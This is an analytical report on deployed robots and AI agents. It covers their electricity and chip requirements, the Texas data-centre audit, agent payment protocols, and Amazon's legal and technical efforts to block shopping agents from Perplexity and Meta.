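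Most robots at work don't depend on learned models. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, write that most deployed robots are still single-purpose machines for repetitive jobs such as painting cars. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026), factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year. Asséo writes that China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59% of the world total. The federation's totals don't separate robots with fixed programs from those with learned control, so a rise in the totals isn't evidence that learned control is spreading. The same applies to the almost 250,000 professional service robots that suppliers shipped in 2025, mostly for transport, logistics and other commercial work.

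Humanoids are a better sign of interest in learned control, though their market is still small. Rachman and colleagues put shipments at about 2,500 in 2024 and cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. According to the research firm Counterpoint, entertainment, research and data collection accounted for over 60% of robots shipped in the first half of 2026, a figure the Hindustan Times uses to argue that humanoids do little other work at scale. Robots bought to collect training data may be good investments, but they aren't yet doing the work they are training for. If these uses made up over 60% of humanoid shipments all year, fewer than 33,000 of the 82,000 would go to ordinary jobs.

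Driverless taxis have gone further in one respect, since they carry paying passengers among people who never agreed to take part in a test. Waymo and Wayve train their driving software partly in world models, which generate interactive scenes that can include events too rare or dangerous to stage on a road. Fleet size alone is a poor guide to how well these cars work. Judging that also requires knowing how many trips they make without a driver on board and how often remote staff have to step in, just as judging Robot A required knowing its failures as well as its speed.

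Remote staff also make it harder to tell what a robot can do by itself. Some delivery companies employ workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of partly autonomous vehicles. If one person watches five vehicles, each vehicle still takes a fifth of that person's time. The business may be profitable, but its delivery count reflects the work of both the person and the software.

### All at once or task by task

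Some developers expect robots to spread very quickly once they are skilled enough. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, argues that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous actions, existing AI models will be able to combine them into complex tasks. He expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. Sales could speed up progress, because every robot in use can collect data to train the next. Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, is more cautious, but three years ago he thought robots would "probably not" be part of daily life in his lifetime, and he now estimates five to ten years.

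Asséo and Candelon expect robots to spread one task at a time. They say cleaning and inspection robots already work at scale, and expect manipulation on assembly lines within three years, shelf-stacking and customer service within five, and general help at home within 10 to 15. These are estimates from two investors, and Asséo helps sell AgiBot's robots in Europe. They also think robots are arriving faster than companies or governments are preparing for them.

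Much of the disagreement is about how much new data a robot that has learned one task needs to learn the next. If each new task takes an hour of robot data, a company could teach a robot hundreds in a year. *EgoWild2Dex* suggests this is possible for some tasks, but its success rate on unfamiliar objects is only 30–40%, so a robot may still fail with a new bottle or bolt. The model that learned to pick things up in LIBERO but could barely align blocks elsewhere also fits better with the view that robots must learn task by task.

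Gajewski's argument depends even more on the word "reliably". Rachman and colleagues note that a robot that gets 99% of its movements right still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. If mistakes are independent, that robot would complete a 200-movement assembly without a mistake only about 13% of the time. A planner that notices and corrects mistakes would do better, as long as they haven't damaged the part.

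Asséo and Candelon's forecast covers factories, warehouses, commercial buildings and homes. It does not include cable trenches or offshore platforms, where the weather alone makes work harder than in a warehouse. Robot dogs have begun to make inspection rounds at oil refineries, so one might eventually listen to the pump for the operator in Stavanger, but changing the pump would still need a crew and a helicopter.

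## The computing power and electricity that agents need

The model that plans the pump repair may run in a data centre hundreds of kilometres from Stavanger. Producing one plan takes little electricity, but a company that keeps thousands of agents running needs a building full of chips and a grid connection large enough to power them.

### From one task to a grid connection

*Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much electricity an agent used while fixing bugs in open-source software. The agent attempted 50 tasks, one at a time, on a single server with two graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of a language model's calculations. It ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters that is much smaller than the leading commercial models.

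An average task went roughly like this:

1. The harness sent the model a bug report, and the model answered with a tool call, such as a command to search the code. Over the whole task, the model wrote about 51,000 tokens.
2. At an average of 24 tokens a second, including pauses to read files and run tests, this took about 35 minutes.
3. The server drew 1,406 watts on average. Over 35 minutes that comes to 0.83 kilowatt-hours (kWh), as much as a 2,000-watt kettle uses in 25 minutes.
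4. A data centre also needs power for cooling and loses some in its own electrical equipment. If this adds 20%, the agent needs about 1.7 kilowatts from the grid.

The electricity bill depends mainly on how many kilowatt-hours the building uses, but the grid connection must be large enough for its highest power draw. A thousand of these servers would need a 1.7-megawatt (MW) connection even if they were idle every night.

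### Why an agent uses more than a chat reply

A simple chat reply takes one call to the model, while an agent makes a new call after every action. For *The real energy use of agentic AI* in The Climate Brink, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather reviewed eight weeks of his own Claude Code records from 2026. His 1,138 prompts led to just over 14,000 model calls.

Each call also gives the model more to read than the last, because the harness sends back the history of the task. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and every call adds 2,000. After *n* calls, the model has read this many tokens:

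10,000 × *n* + 2,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The total is 2.95 million tokens for 50 calls and 10.9 million for 100, so a task twice as long requires the model to read 3.7 times as many tokens. If each call adds about the same number of tokens to the context, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, although Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the growth exponential in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*. They ran eight models on 500 software problems and found that an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code.

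Most of the text an agent's model reads is repeated, so servers can reduce the computation needed by storing the results of processing earlier text in a cache. According to *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026), the median request from GitHub Copilot's coding agent contains 68,000 tokens, of which about 63,000 come from the cache. The model writes only 247 tokens in reply. The agent's request is at least about 65 times as long as a median chat prompt, which has between 750 and 1,050 tokens.

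Failed attempts add to the total. The models in Bai and colleagues' tests generally used more tokens on problems that none of them solved than on problems that all of them solved. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more per problem. The most expensive runs often reopened and edited the same files repeatedly, and they were no more likely to succeed than moderately priced ones. If an agent succeeds in half its attempts, each completed task takes, on average, the energy of two attempts.

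Agents also need ordinary processors (CPUs) to run their tools. *AgentLens* (2026) found that tools usually keep the CPU busy while they run. CPUs drew 24% of the server's power in Luo and colleagues' agent test, but they drew slightly more when the server was answering ordinary chat prompts without tools. Most of that 24% therefore went to keeping the server on. Tools affect the price of a task more than its power use, since developers often rent the isolated computers on which agents run code.

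Some jobs don't need an agent. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared setups of increasing complexity on software tasks. The one without an agent used the least energy in 11 of 15 comparisons, and the one with several agents never did.

### Energy and price per task

Estimates of the energy used for a chat reply are fairly close together. Google estimates that its median Gemini text prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

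Estimates for agents vary much more because a task can be almost any size. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) estimated energy use from the token counts of his own Claude Code sessions. His median session used about 41 Wh and 24 model calls, while Hausfather's used about 600 Wh and more than a hundred calls.

| Task | Electricity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | Company figure |
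| Free chatbot's reply to 100 words | 0.6 Wh | Estimate, including model development |
| Coding session with 24 model calls | 41 Wh | Estimate from token counts |
| Coding session with over 100 model calls | 600 Wh (250–1,200) | Estimate from token counts |
| Bug fix by one agent with a server to itself | 830 Wh | Measurement of the whole server |

Hausfather estimated that his AI use took about 170 kWh of electricity over eight weeks, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. The range is wide because 96% of his 3.2 billion tokens were cached text that the model read again, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how much energy that takes. He assumed that rereading cached text takes a tenth as much energy as processing new text because companies charge about a tenth as much for it, but prices may not be proportional to electricity use.

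Estimates like these may be unreliable. Krupp, Geißler and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Sustainable Web Agents*, estimated the energy use of MindAct, an open-source agent that navigates websites, and then measured it. Their estimate was seven times too high, even though they could inspect the agent's code and models. They also measured five web agents on the same tasks. The least efficient used ten times as much energy as the most efficient, which also had the highest success rate.

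Claims that agents use many times a chatbot's energy also need careful reading. Melbourne Business School's *AI agents are scaling fast and so is their energy footprint* cites a study that puts an agent's energy use at 62 to 136 times that of a single model response. *KAIROS* (2026) cites 100 to 1,000 times, and Hausfather estimates about 600 times. These figures could all be right if they describe different kinds of work.

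Suppose new input costs $3 per million tokens, cached input $0.30 and output $15. If the model writes 250 tokens per call, the 50-call task above costs about $1.36, or about $9 without the cache. Cached input accounts for 63% of the $1.36. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found a similar pattern in records of real agents, where the cached share of the cost rose to between 53% and 73% as contexts grew. Removing old material from the context reduces the input to every later call, but it also invalidates the cache from the point of removal onward, so doing this too often can raise the total cost.

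*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) estimated that, for agents that run code and search the web, rented computers and search services cost more than the model when the agent relied heavily on tools.

Electricity is a small part of the price of using an agent. At 10 cents per kWh, the electricity for one of Luo and colleagues' bug fixes would cost about 8 cents. Couch's heavy use came to $15 to $20 a day at public token prices, according to Willison, and used about as much electricity each day as running a dishwasher once.

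### The power of a fleet

The power that a group of agents needs is

*P* = *N* × *r* × *e* × *k*

*N* is the number of agents running at once, *r* is the number of tokens each generates per second, and *e* is the energy used per generated token, in joules. *k* is the facility overhead, the building's total power divided by the power its servers use. The result is in watts because a watt is one joule per second.

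In September 2026 Anthropic reported 30,000 simultaneous agents on its main internal platform. It has not published how much energy its models use per token, so this section uses figures from Luo and colleagues' server instead. That server used 58.4 joules per written token when it ran one agent and 0.92 joules when it answered many chat prompts together, a 63-fold difference.

Much of this comes from batching. To write a token, a GPU has to read the model's parameters from its memory. If it serves 20 requests together, it can use one read for all of them. When the server solved maths problems one at a time, without tools, it used about 30 joules per token, 32 times as much as the busy chat server. The agent's longer context and tool use only about doubled that. A company with 30,000 agents can batch their requests, so it would avoid most of the extra energy use seen in the single-agent test.

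The table uses 24 tokens per second for each agent and an assumed overhead of 1.2. Its last column divides the power of xAI's Colossus 2 by the power per agent, which gives the number of agents the site could power. Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 MW.

| Case | Power per agent | 30,000 agents | Agents on 946 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
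| Low: 0.92 joules per token | 26 W | 0.8 MW | 36 million |
| Assumed value | 500 W | 15 MW | 1.9 million |
| High: 58.4 joules per token | 1,680 W | 50 MW | 560,000 |

The low case is almost certainly too low. It is based on short chat prompts, with no long histories to process, and on a smaller model than Anthropic's staff would use. The high case assumes that every agent has its own server, which would be wasteful at this scale, although a larger model could use more energy per token than the one in the test.

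Hausfather's records provide a rough check on the 500-watt assumption. His agent use averaged 3.0 kWh a day. If one agent was working eight hours a day, it drew about 375 watts, or between 150 and 740 watts across his range of estimates. On some days he ran several agents at once, which would lower the figure per agent. At 375 watts each, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would need about 11 MW, a little over 1% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

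The 1.9 million figure is an upper limit for a site that only runs agents. AI companies also use their data centres to train models and run experiments, and they have to keep some capacity free for busy periods. An agent may also count as running "simultaneously" with others while it uses almost no GPU time, for example during a two-hour wait for a test to finish.

### On the device or far away

Data centres usually run a model more efficiently than a laptop can, because they can batch requests from thousands of users. *AgentStop* (2026), which measured coding agents on an Apple laptop, notes that the performance per watt of small local models on simpler tasks has been improving two- to threefold each year, but that the gap with data centres remains large.

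The computing has to be on the device or on site when a late or missing answer could cause damage. A distance of 1,000 kilometres alone adds about 10 milliseconds to a round trip over optical fibre. That wouldn't matter for grid dispatch every five minutes, but it would take up half the time between movements for a robot arm making 50 a second. A protective relay can't depend on a connection that might fail. Plants may also keep an AI system on site for security.

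An onboard computer draws power from the robot's battery. At 100 watts, it would drain a one-kilowatt-hour battery in ten hours even if the robot never moved. Developers can run only the fast layers on the robot and the slow planner elsewhere, as long as the robot can stop safely when the planner doesn't respond.

Most office and coding agents could run almost anywhere. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) recommends keeping models that answer users' requests close to those users to shorten delays, while batch analysis can move to wherever energy is available. Chat needs short delays, but many agents are more like batch analysis. If each call takes 50 milliseconds longer because the data centre is far away, a 100-call task takes five extra seconds. Someone who has left an agent to fix a bug for half an hour won't notice. Laws on where data may be stored can still keep the work in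 one country.

### Chips and memory

More power is useless without chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Agents need especially large amounts of memory, because each task's cached history has to be stored somewhere fast enough for the GPU to use. *KAIROS* notes that these histories fill GPU memory unevenly as tasks go on.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, uses about 131 kilobytes of memory for each token of context. The median Copilot request of 68,000 tokens would therefore take up about 9 gigabytes. On a GPU with 96 gigabytes, like those in Luo and colleagues' server, the model would take up about 16, leaving room for about nine such agents. A chat prompt of 1,000 tokens needs only about 0.13 gigabytes, so the same GPU could hold hundreds. Long contexts thus make batching harder, and a shortage of memory can limit the number of agents even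 when there is power to spare. Harnesses that move idle histories to cheaper memory can fit in more agents, but they must reload each history when its agent resumes.

Governments can restrict the supply further. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and has changed the limits several times. Cruzes cites export controls and sanctions as evidence that decisions made elsewhere can cut off a country's access to computing. So even a country with plenty of cheap electricity may be unable to run many agents unless it can make its own chips or rent computing abroad.

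### Why electricity is local and slow to add

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, including for ordinary websites and storage as well as AI, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). That is an average of about 55 gigawatts (GW), and less than 2% of the world's electricity. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents needed 500 watts throughout the year, together they would use about 0.13 TWh, or less than 0.03% of the IEA's total.

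The difficulty is getting enough of that electricity to one place. A data centre elsewhere in Texas may not be able to use a surplus in West Texas if the lines between them are full. Supplying a large new site can require more generation, new transmission lines, and a substation with transformers big enough for the load. Cruzes points out that companies can install computers fairly quickly, while grids, substations and permits take much longer.

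A developer first asks the grid operator for a connection. Engineers then study whether the grid could supply the site at the busiest hour of the year without overloading a line, and which upgrades it would need. A large request can change the study results for every later one, so requests form a queue. Applying costs much less than building, so developers may apply in several places for a data centre they mean to build once. This fills the queue with projects that will never be built and delays the real ones.

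Some companies avoid the wait by generating power on site, usually with natural gas. Ostrovsky writes that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days this way. The turbines at xAI's Colossus 1 site in Memphis reportedly lacked pollution controls. Researchers found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung diseases, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after xAI installed the turbines.

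### The Texas pause

Texas has received requests for more electricity than its grid could supply. By August 2026, more than 1,800 projects were seeking connections totalling 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). The state's record demand, set that July, was 91 GW.

On 3 August Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data-centre project in the queue before any more could go ahead. The audit asked about electricity and water use, tax breaks, ownership and effects on nearby communities. Four days later ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, postponed its planned notices to the first batch of large projects. The research firm BNEF warned that the audit might cost projects as much as $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

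The order was narrower than it first appeared. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the state's utility commission let ERCOT keep processing projects during its audit in a decision on 20 August. Data centres that were already approved and under construction were exempt, as were those that generated their own power and needed no grid connection, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). But Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that ERCOT said it would approve no large data centres until after the November elections.

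In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for these projects too. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, and the first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that ERCOT had told the agency the audit was complete, but Kern says ERCOT had only finished collecting information. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) supports Kern's account, reporting that on 3 December ERCOT still planned to complete the audit by the 10th and present its findings a week later.

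By then 95% of the projects in the audit had responded, but the public may learn little about individual sites. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, and only six had shown they were willing.

The pause could also return as a moratorium. Gina Hinojosa, who takes over as governor on 19 January 2027, has promised one until legislators pass stricter rules, and their session runs until May. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites the research firm Modo Energy's count of 25 GW of projects under construction, 4.6 GW with permits, and 90 GW only announced or under study. The total is about 120 GW, a quarter of the 474 GW in the queue. A moratorium only on projects without permits would not affect the 25 GW under construction, but one that stopped construction would affect those buildings and the companies planning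 to use them.

Texas had already tried to make speculative requests more expensive. Most large projects had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt to enter the first batch, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections*. For a 500 MW data centre that is $25 million, which would discourage a landowner with no customer but would be unlikely to deter a company planning to spend billions. A state law passed in 2025 also requires applicants to prove that they control a site and to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas. The size of the queue is therefore poor evidence of how much computing capacity anyone will build.

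### Is power the binding constraint?

A binding constraint is the input that limits total output, so adding more of the other inputs doesn't help. If power is the binding constraint on AI, finished chips should sit unused for lack of electricity, and any new power connection should quickly be used to capacity. Some buildings with power should be waiting for equipment if the constraint is chips.

There is a good case that electricity supply limits AI computing. Cruzes argues that the limit is now whether a site can support the chips, as well as the supply of chips, and *KAIROS* describes data centres as increasingly short of power. Ostrovsky writes that grid connections have delayed AI companies. The companies' willingness to install gas turbines is stronger evidence than these statements, since a company that could easily connect to the grid would have less reason to build a power station.

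But the turbines also show that companies with enough money can get around a missing connection. Suppose a GPU costs $30,000, lasts four years and draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The chip then costs $7,500 a year. Running it constantly uses about 17,500 kWh a year, which costs about $1,050 at 6 cents per kWh. If the price of electricity doubled, the combined cost would rise by only about 12%. Ostrovsky argues more generally that companies that can pay for chips can probably pay for power, so supply should eventually grow. He may be right about the long run, but a company whose permit is on hold can't solve that problem by paying more for electricity.

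Chips could be the tighter limit where construction is well under way. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, the 25 GW of projects under construction in Texas would need 12.5 million GPUs. Brandt Vermillion of Modo Energy told Zeitlin that if Hinojosa stops only projects without permits, people should worry more about supply problems such as getting enough chips. He was discussing one state and one possible policy, so his comment doesn't show that chips are the limit everywhere. Testing whether they are would require figures for chips in storage and for powered data center space without chips, which companies have little reason to publish.

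More efficient computing helps with either shortage. In the fleet formula, halving the joules per token doubles the number of agents that the same power can support. Leading AI chips have doubled their calculations per joule about every two years, and Google says better software and hardware cut the energy used by its median Gemini prompt 33-fold in one year. These gains have made agents cheaper. But the power needs of data centres have been doubling every year, according to Ostrovsky, because companies have used the savings to run larger models for more people.

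Simple power-saving settings don't free up much power either. Luo and colleagues limited each GPU to 400 watts without slowing reasoning tasks, but the GPUs had been drawing only about 420 watts before. With a 300-watt limit, the server became three times slower and used 2.5 times as much energy per token.

Flexible demand is more promising. Grid operators have to plan for a few very busy hours, so much of the system has spare capacity at other times. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could accommodate another 76 GW of demand if data centres cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times. For a site running constantly, a 0.25% cut equals about 22 hours of full shutdown a year. He adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

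Agents could make it easier for data centres to cut their electricity use when demand peaks, depending on the agents' work. An agent reviewing old contracts can stop at five in the afternoon and resume at nine. An agent handling alarms at a power station can't, because the station's operators may need it most on a very hot evening. A data centre's operator would have to know which agents can wait, and their users would have to accept a delay or pay to avoid it. The 2025 Texas law already requires large new sites to accept disconnection in an emergency, so anyone relying on an agent there needs a fallback.

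A shortage at any one site also affects agents less than model training, because training ties thousands of chips into one calculation, usually in one place. A company could spread the 1.9 million agents that could fill Colossus 2 over twenty smaller sites with spare power connections. This weakens the claim that power limits agents, though it may still limit the largest training sites and projects in crowded areas such as Texas.

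Most organisations experience the shortage as higher token prices or usage caps. An airline running 200 agents at 500 watts each would need about 0.1 MW, which a cloud company can supply without building anything. The airline needs an account, a contract and a way to pay, but not its own place in a connection queue.

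## How agents gain access to markets and services

An agent needs an account, a contract and a means of payment to buy goods and services. Other companies supply these, and any of them can refuse. Suppose a circulation pump fails in an office building, and the manager tells an agent to buy a replacement and have it fitted for no more than $5,000 in total. Choosing a pump may be easier for the agent than arranging the account, contract and payment.

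### What the purchase takes

The agent needs an account with a supplier but can't open one in its own name. In *The Agent Economy*, a proposal for agents to trade over blockchains, Xu (2026) points out that agents have no legal status and can't get government identification. Banks and card networks therefore deal with them only through a person or company, in this case the company that runs the building.

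When an agent logs in to a supplier's site to buy something for a company, the supplier can see whose account it is using, but not what the company has allowed it to buy. If the agent uses a manager's password, an order she asked for looks the same as one the agent placed by mistake. It would be better to give the agent its own credential, along with a signed record of whom it acts for, what it may buy, at what price and until when. The company could then cancel the agent's access without locking out the manager.

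The supplier also has to accept automated buyers. Many trade suppliers take orders from their customers' purchasing software, while many online shops forbid bots.

When a user gives an agent $5,000 to buy a pump and have it fitted, a bank or payment company should enforce the limit. If the limit appears only in the agent's instructions, the agent could read it as the budget for the pump alone and overspend when it books the fitter.

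An order placed by a building company's AI agent creates a contract, even if nobody at the company has looked at it. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets programs form contracts without a person reviewing each deal. The parties are the companies using the programs, so the building company generally can't refuse to pay just because its agent misread the supplier's catalogue.

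Someone then has to accept the delivery and check the pump's voltage and pipe connections against the order. The fitter needs a key to the plant room and permission to shut down the cooling.

If the new pump is too small, the manager may have given the wrong model number, the supplier may have listed the pump incorrectly, or the agent may have picked the wrong one. The supplier and the fitter will usually expect the building company to pay, because it is their customer. Whether the company can recover its loss from the agent's developer depends largely on their contract, and software contracts commonly limit how much a customer can claim.

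### Paying by card or by stablecoin

Three open specifications cover payments by agents. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025. That September, Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), and OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP).

A card purchase through ACP goes roughly like this:

1. The agent sends the order to the seller, which replies with the full price, including tax and delivery.
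2. The buyer approves the purchase.
3. The payment company that holds the buyer's card issues a token, a code that works only at this seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time.
4. The seller charges the token through its usual payment company, and the bank that issued the card approves or declines.

The agent never handles the card number. It uses a token that is valid for up to $4,300 at one pump supplier for the next hour, so a thief couldn't spend it anywhere else.

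AP2 adds signed records, called mandates, as evidence of what the buyer wanted. If the manager is present, she signs the exact basket and price. If she isn't, she can sign conditions in advance, such as a particular model for less than $4,300 by Friday, and the agent may buy once a seller meets them. If she later disputes the charge, the bank can compare the order with what she signed. The mandate protects her only against purchases that break her conditions. If she left out the voltage, the agent could buy a pump with the wrong motor and still comply.

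x402 takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a web status code. Suppose the agent wants a technical data sheet that costs five cents. The server answers its request with the price and an address for payment. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that amount and sends the request again. The server, or a service acting for it, checks the signature and transfers the money in stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuer aims to keep each one worth a dollar. The agent then gets the data sheet without ever opening an account with the seller.

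| | Card-based (ACP) | Stablecoin-based (x402) |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The buyer approves, and the card's bank can still decline | The wallet's key signs, and no bank reviews the payment |
| Spending limits | The token caps the seller, amount and time, and the card has its own limit | The wallet's software can set caps, and the wallet's balance is the last limit |
| Refunds | The seller can refund the card, or the buyer can dispute the charge with the bank | The seller has to send the money back as a new payment |
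| Fraud | Banks look for suspicious charges and can reverse them | Anyone who gets the key can spend the balance, and transfers are usually final |

AP2 can use either kind of payment, so it competes with the other two less than their names suggest.

Card protections mainly cover stolen cards, missing goods and goods that don't match their description. This leaves a gap when an agent buys on a customer's behalf. If the agent uses a valid token to order the wrong pump and the seller delivers the pump it ordered, the customer has authorised the charge and the goods match their description. A mandate recording that authorisation could then help the seller more than the customer.

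Stablecoin payments lack refunds, so Xu proposes using a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds the money until the seller meets a condition. This works well if one agent hires another for a calculation and software can verify the result. But a program on a blockchain cannot detect on its own whether a pump leaks. Somebody has to inspect the pump and report back, and the contract relies on that person's report to release the money.

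Xu's case for stablecoins is stronger for very small payments. Card processors charge about 30 cents plus a percentage, so if a model's answer costs a tenth of a cent, the fixed fee alone is 300 times the price. On a $4,000 pump, the fixed fee is less than 0.01% of the price. But a supplier can avoid most of the fixed fee on small payments by sending one bill for 30,000 answers, which reduces it to 1% of the total. Stablecoins are therefore most useful when an agent makes a single tiny purchase from a seller it may never use again.

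### Purchases and tests

It is unclear how many real purchases go through any of the three protocols, and a count of payments isn't enough to tell. With x402, a developer testing a service can send money back and forth between two of their own wallets for very little. Even a million payments of a tenth of a cent would total only $1,000, a quarter of the price of the pump.

A useful count of agent payments would leave out transfers between wallets with the same owner. It would show how many independent sellers received payments from repeat buyers, and how much those sellers received. For card purchases, it would subtract returns. It would also separate orders that the agent completed from orders that a person paid for after the agent sent them to the seller's checkout.

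Lists of partner companies are even weaker evidence. Zhu and Cai treat a specification as evidence that its developers have defined certain messages, but not that anyone implements them correctly. They treat a product's launch as evidence that it is available, but not that it is reliable. New protocols can also exclude sellers, a risk that Gondauri and Batiashvili identify. A small pump dealer that supports none of the three protocols may not appear in an agent's search.

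### How a platform turns an agent away

A seller can refuse agents in its terms of service, block them technically or sue their developers. Amazon has done all three.

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an assistant that shops for its users. Amazon asked Meta to remove the Amazon store from Muse, and Meta declined. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of 20 September. People who sent Muse to the store saw a pop-up saying that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had agreed to.

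The terms gave Amazon a reason to refuse access, and it enforced the refusal with a block. To block an agent, a site first has to recognise it, for example by looking for requests that arrive too quickly, logins from unusual places or mouse movements that no person would make. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. But agents that identify themselves are the easiest to block, so developers have little reason to build them that way unless platforms let such agents in.

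*Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (Mondaq, 2026), a law firm's alert, advises retailers to ban automated agents explicitly, limit how fast an account can place orders, and, in case of a later lawsuit, keep records of their warnings and of any attempts to get around a block.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity in a California federal court in November 2025. According to Mondaq, Amazon alleged that Comet made the assistant's requests look like ordinary browsing, that Perplexity ignored several warnings, and that private account details passed through Perplexity's servers. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026), Amazon also says that the companies agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping and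 that Perplexity later restarted it with its agent disguised as the Chrome browser.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a ban that would have applied while the case continued. It never took effect because the courts put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law from 1986, and on a similar California law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists what a company has to prove under the federal law. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a protected computer without permission, or exceeded its permission, and obtained information from the computer. The loss must total at least $5,000 within a year.

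The appeal depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026) quotes the court's description of how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's own computer therefore visits the site, guided by Perplexity's servers.

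On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction. It held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", and that the user was the one who accessed Amazon with its help. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges worried Amazon's reading of the law could have exposed ordinary users to criminal charges for shopping with an agent.

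This was the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The court decided only what "access" means for this assistant under these two laws. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service.

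On 10 September, the appeals court again rejected Amazon's request to block Perplexity, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. The complaint also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a statement that, according to Amazon, Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

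Eslinger (2026) reports in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable. On 1 December the judge cut part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, though Amazon has not yet proved them (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on how the assistant reached Amazon through the user's computer, so the result could differ for a version that connects another way.

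The ruling protects Perplexity partly by making the user responsible for the visit. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the decision alongside McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users. Suing individual shoppers would be expensive and unpopular, but closing an account costs Amazon almost nothing. If the building company's agent uses a site whose terms forbid shopping by agents, the company could lose the account it uses for all its other orders.

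### Open access and the platforms' reasons for control

Perplexity argues for open access on the grounds that people should be free to choose the software they shop with, as they already choose a browser. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, and the Knight First Amendment Institute urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*). The browser maker Mozilla joined another brief supporting Perplexity, EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). Judge Milan Smith wrote in the August opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

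Perplexity also says Amazon wants to protect its advertising, since agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it. Amazon charges sellers for sponsored placements, but an agent that ranks pumps by price and reliability has no reason to favour them. Amazon would therefore have a commercial reason to refuse even a safe agent.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also told reporters that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, scrapes account data and shows people products without regard to their shopping history. When Meta launched Muse, it said that users' passwords go into secure storage, where the agent can use them but not see them. An outside audit would be better evidence than either company's statement.

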